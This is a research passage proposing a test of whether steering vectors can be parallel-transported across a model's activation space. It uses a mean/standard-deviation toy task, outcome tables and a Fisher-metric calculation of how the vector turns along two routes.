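A direct test would carry a steering direction from an activation A to an activation D by two routes, one through B and one through C, and then steer at D. The lists of numbers that Sarfati and colleagues used are a good place to start, because researchers can generate activations anywhere along a route and read both the target and an important side effect from the output. For example, the direction could raise the mean μ, the target, without changing the standard deviation σ, the side effect.

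| Point | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 50 |
| C | 400 | 100 |
| D | 500 | 100 |

At D, the researchers would compare the two transported vectors with the unmoved vector from A and with a direction estimated from examples at D, which transport must not use. A field learned without any data near D would test the claim that learned fields generalise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of 23 steering methods and baselines, includes a useful control, which is a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels.

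The comparison should measure the vectors' effects on behaviour instead of their cosine similarity, because Braun found that quite different vectors can work equally well. Researchers could adjust each vector's strength until it raises the mean by the same amount, then compare the change in σ, the probability of tokens that aren't numbers, and the effect on unrelated text. A vector that can't raise the mean at any reasonable strength has failed. Repeating each route with fresh activations would show how much of the difference between routes is estimation error.

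| Result at D | What follows |
|---|---|
| Both routes match the direction estimated at D and beat the unmoved vector | Transport works here, by either route |
| Only one route matches it | Transport needs a rule for choosing the route |
| Both routes do worse than the unmoved vector | The connection is wrong for this concept |
| The unmoved vector matches it | This region doesn't need transport |

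For one connection, we can work out the transported vectors in advance. If the model's outputs are exactly normal distributions, the Fisher metric gives a small change the squared length

(dμ² + 2dσ²) / σ²

This surface has a Gaussian curvature of −1/2 everywhere. Under its Levi-Civita connection, changing only σ doesn't turn a vector relative to the μ and σ directions. Raising the mean by m at a fixed σ turns the vector by m/(√2 σ) radians, in the sense that runs from the direction of increasing μ towards the direction of decreasing σ. The turn is 81.0° on the path through B, where the mean changes at σ = 50, and 40.5° on the path through C, where it changes at σ = 100.

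| Route for a vector that raises the mean by 5 at A | Change in mean at D | Change in standard deviation at D |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | +1.6 | −7.0 |
| Through C | +7.6 | −4.6 |
| Along the geodesic from A to D | +6.4 | −5.5 |

The two routes give directions that differ by 40.5°, and all three vectors narrow the distribution, which the original vector did not do. For this concept, Levi-Civita transport with the output pullback metric should therefore fail even if researchers estimate it perfectly. The Euclidean metric restricted to the activation surface might do better or worse, depending on the surface's intrinsic curvature, which nobody has measured. Researchers would need to choose the metric and connection before looking at the results at D, because if they try enough candidates, one is likely to fit by chance.
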